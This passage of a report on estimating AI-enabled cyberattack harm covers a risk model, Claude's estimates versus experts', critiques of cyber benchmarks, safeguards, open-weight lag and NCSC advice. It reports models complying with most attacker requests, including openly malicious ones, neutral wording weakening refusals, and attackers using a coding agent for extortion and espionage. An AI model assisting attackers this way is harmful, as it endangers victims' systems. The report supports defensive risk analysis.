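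Some of the estimates are clearly unreliable. Current AI lowered the estimated harm from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. Claude thought that AI tools might hinder or mislead skilled attackers, and it also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. The second reason can lower the result even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

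average = (a + 4m + b)/6

Suppose that the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could range from $1 million to $20 million. The average is $4.8 million. If Claude raises the most likely value to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $4 million, the average falls by almost half, to $2.6 million, because the top of the range has dropped from $20 million to $4 million.

In the ransomware scenario, the only one with estimates from both Claude and human experts, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. If its estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70 per cent below the experts', their product would be 0.3³, or about 3 per cent of the human figure. In fact, the experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times as high as Claude's.

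We cannot tell from the human estimates which is right. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard. There is little good data to check the estimates against, because attackers do not publish their failures. The UK's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Such figures help to estimate N and D but leave out attempts that went unnoticed or unreported.

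Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, yet the risk model uses both to estimate the success of phishing, where it finds the largest effect. The model also measures harm only in dollars. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 cut off millions of benefit claimants from many online services, and that they still had no access on the fifth day. Repair costs would capture only part of the harm to those claimants.

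Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the disagreement between Claude and the human experts supports that advice. The method is still useful for finding where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may find that one expects twice as many attackers and the other expects more damage per attack. Once they know this, they can look for evidence on those two estimates.

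### The case against capability tests, and for early warning

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often treat a solved challenge as direct evidence of danger. A capability causes harm only if attackers adopt it, which they will do only if it saves money, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The amount of harm depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

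Phishing is the main example. Models had been able to write convincing messages since at least 2022, and researchers expected a wave of new attacks, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023. Another count of phishing attacks fell suddenly in March 2023, when a service that gave away free web addresses closed. This suggests that attackers were limited more by access to web addresses than by their ability to write messages. Some scammers may not want better messages, since an obviously suspicious one attracts only the most gullible victims. However, reports are an imperfect count of attacks, and the first year's figures would look the same if scammers were simply slow to adopt the models.

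Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested models as chat assistants for attackers, using 100 requests for help with specific technical tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to at least 90 per cent of the requests and answered between 33 and 55 per cent correctly. Despite these scores, the researchers rated the risk as moderate, because a chat assistant speeds up known methods but neither lets one person attack many more targets nor turns a complete novice into an attacker. RAND's later trial, in which people with chat assistants showed little statistically significant improvement, supports that rating. The rating is still a judgement, because the researchers' framework lists factors to consider but gives no rule for weighing them against each other.

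The main counterargument, which the two researchers discuss, is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. A small change in price or software can make a skill useful to attackers, and broad testing reveals the skill before that happens. Events in 2025 fit this argument. In February the researchers wrote that building agents often took custom software and great skill, and that attackers might adopt them more widely if this changed. By the autumn, Anthropic had reported that an extortionist and an espionage group had both used its ready-made coding agent. Tests of autonomous hacking had already been measuring the relevant skill, though they could not predict when attackers would start using it.

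Both arguments can hold because they concern different uses of a score. A rising score is good evidence that something new may soon be possible, but poor evidence of how much harm will follow. Anthropic used its results in the first way in March 2025, when it presented them as "early warning" signs. Such warnings are most useful when the response takes a long time. An organisation can change a password policy in a day, so it can wait for evidence of real attacks, but replacing an old industrial control system may take years.

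### Safeguards and defenders' gains

Developers' safeguards reduce the number of attackers who get a model's full help. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access, but they leave this factor out of their own results because people could still get round the safeguards of leading models. In the invented example, the model adds $400 million of harm, but it would add $100 million if safeguards let only a quarter of the low-skilled attackers get its help.

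Safeguards work better against openly malicious requests than against neutrally worded ones. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda stated the malicious purpose openly, the three models still complied with between 64 and 81 per cent of the requests, but this was fewer than when the wording was neutral. A system administrator might make many of the neutral requests, so refusing all of them would also hinder honest users.

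For its strongest models, OpenAI also restricts who can use the riskier abilities. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI said after the Zero Energy test that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter safeguards than the version AISI examined, and that people who want broader access go through a further security review. A test without safeguards, like AISI's, measures the risk if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. Testing with safeguards in place gives a result closer to the risk from ordinary customers.

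Defenders can use the same models to lower P. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that government teams were finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC also point to better detection of attacks. In the invented example, defenders would have to cut the low-skilled attackers' success rate to a fifth just to cancel the extra attempts. Well-run organisations may manage this, but they were not the likely victims. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They do not model the defenders' response, so their estimates are probably too high for any organisation that does respond.

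### Open weights and the NCSC's advice of December 2026

Policy researchers call the time between a capability's first appearance and open-weight models matching it an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to prepare while developers still restrict access. For student-level skill, the buffer lasted about six months, from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to the release in August of gpt-oss-120b, which performed at a similar level on Cybench.

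The buffer applies to a fixed level of capability. Closed models may move further ahead in the meantime, but their progress does not help a company whose network the older model could already break into.

In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh took the lag of open-weight models to be 4 to 6 months and concluded that they would probably match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, as Help Net Security reports. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so the lag alone would put the date between January and March. Haigh's wider estimate is sensible because AISI measured the lag before open-weight models had matched the jump made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 also failed to complete any browser exploit in July, which suggests that exploit development could take longer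 to spread.

Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already break into some UK company networks on their own. His advice, as Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine report it, addresses different parts of the harm formula.

| Advice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and put others behind a company login or private network | Fewer attempts reach a system |
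| Fix vulnerabilities within hours, and take old systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them | Lower chance of success |
| Use passkeys or a second login step, and protect administrators' accounts | Lower chance of success |
| Monitor continuously, and be able to isolate a compromised machine | Lower chance of success and less damage |
| Keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack | Less damage |

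This applies whether the attacker is a person or a model, and Haigh acknowledged that none of it is new. It also matches how break-ins usually start. ITPro reports NCSC figures showing that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing program, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work at larger scale, but will not fundamentally change their goals.

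The deadline is probably the hardest part of the advice. An organisation that repairs flaws once a month cannot start repairing them within hours just by buying a tool, because it first has to know which systems it owns and test each repair before installing it. Haigh also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, including any that relied on the "undergraduate" verdict of March 2025.
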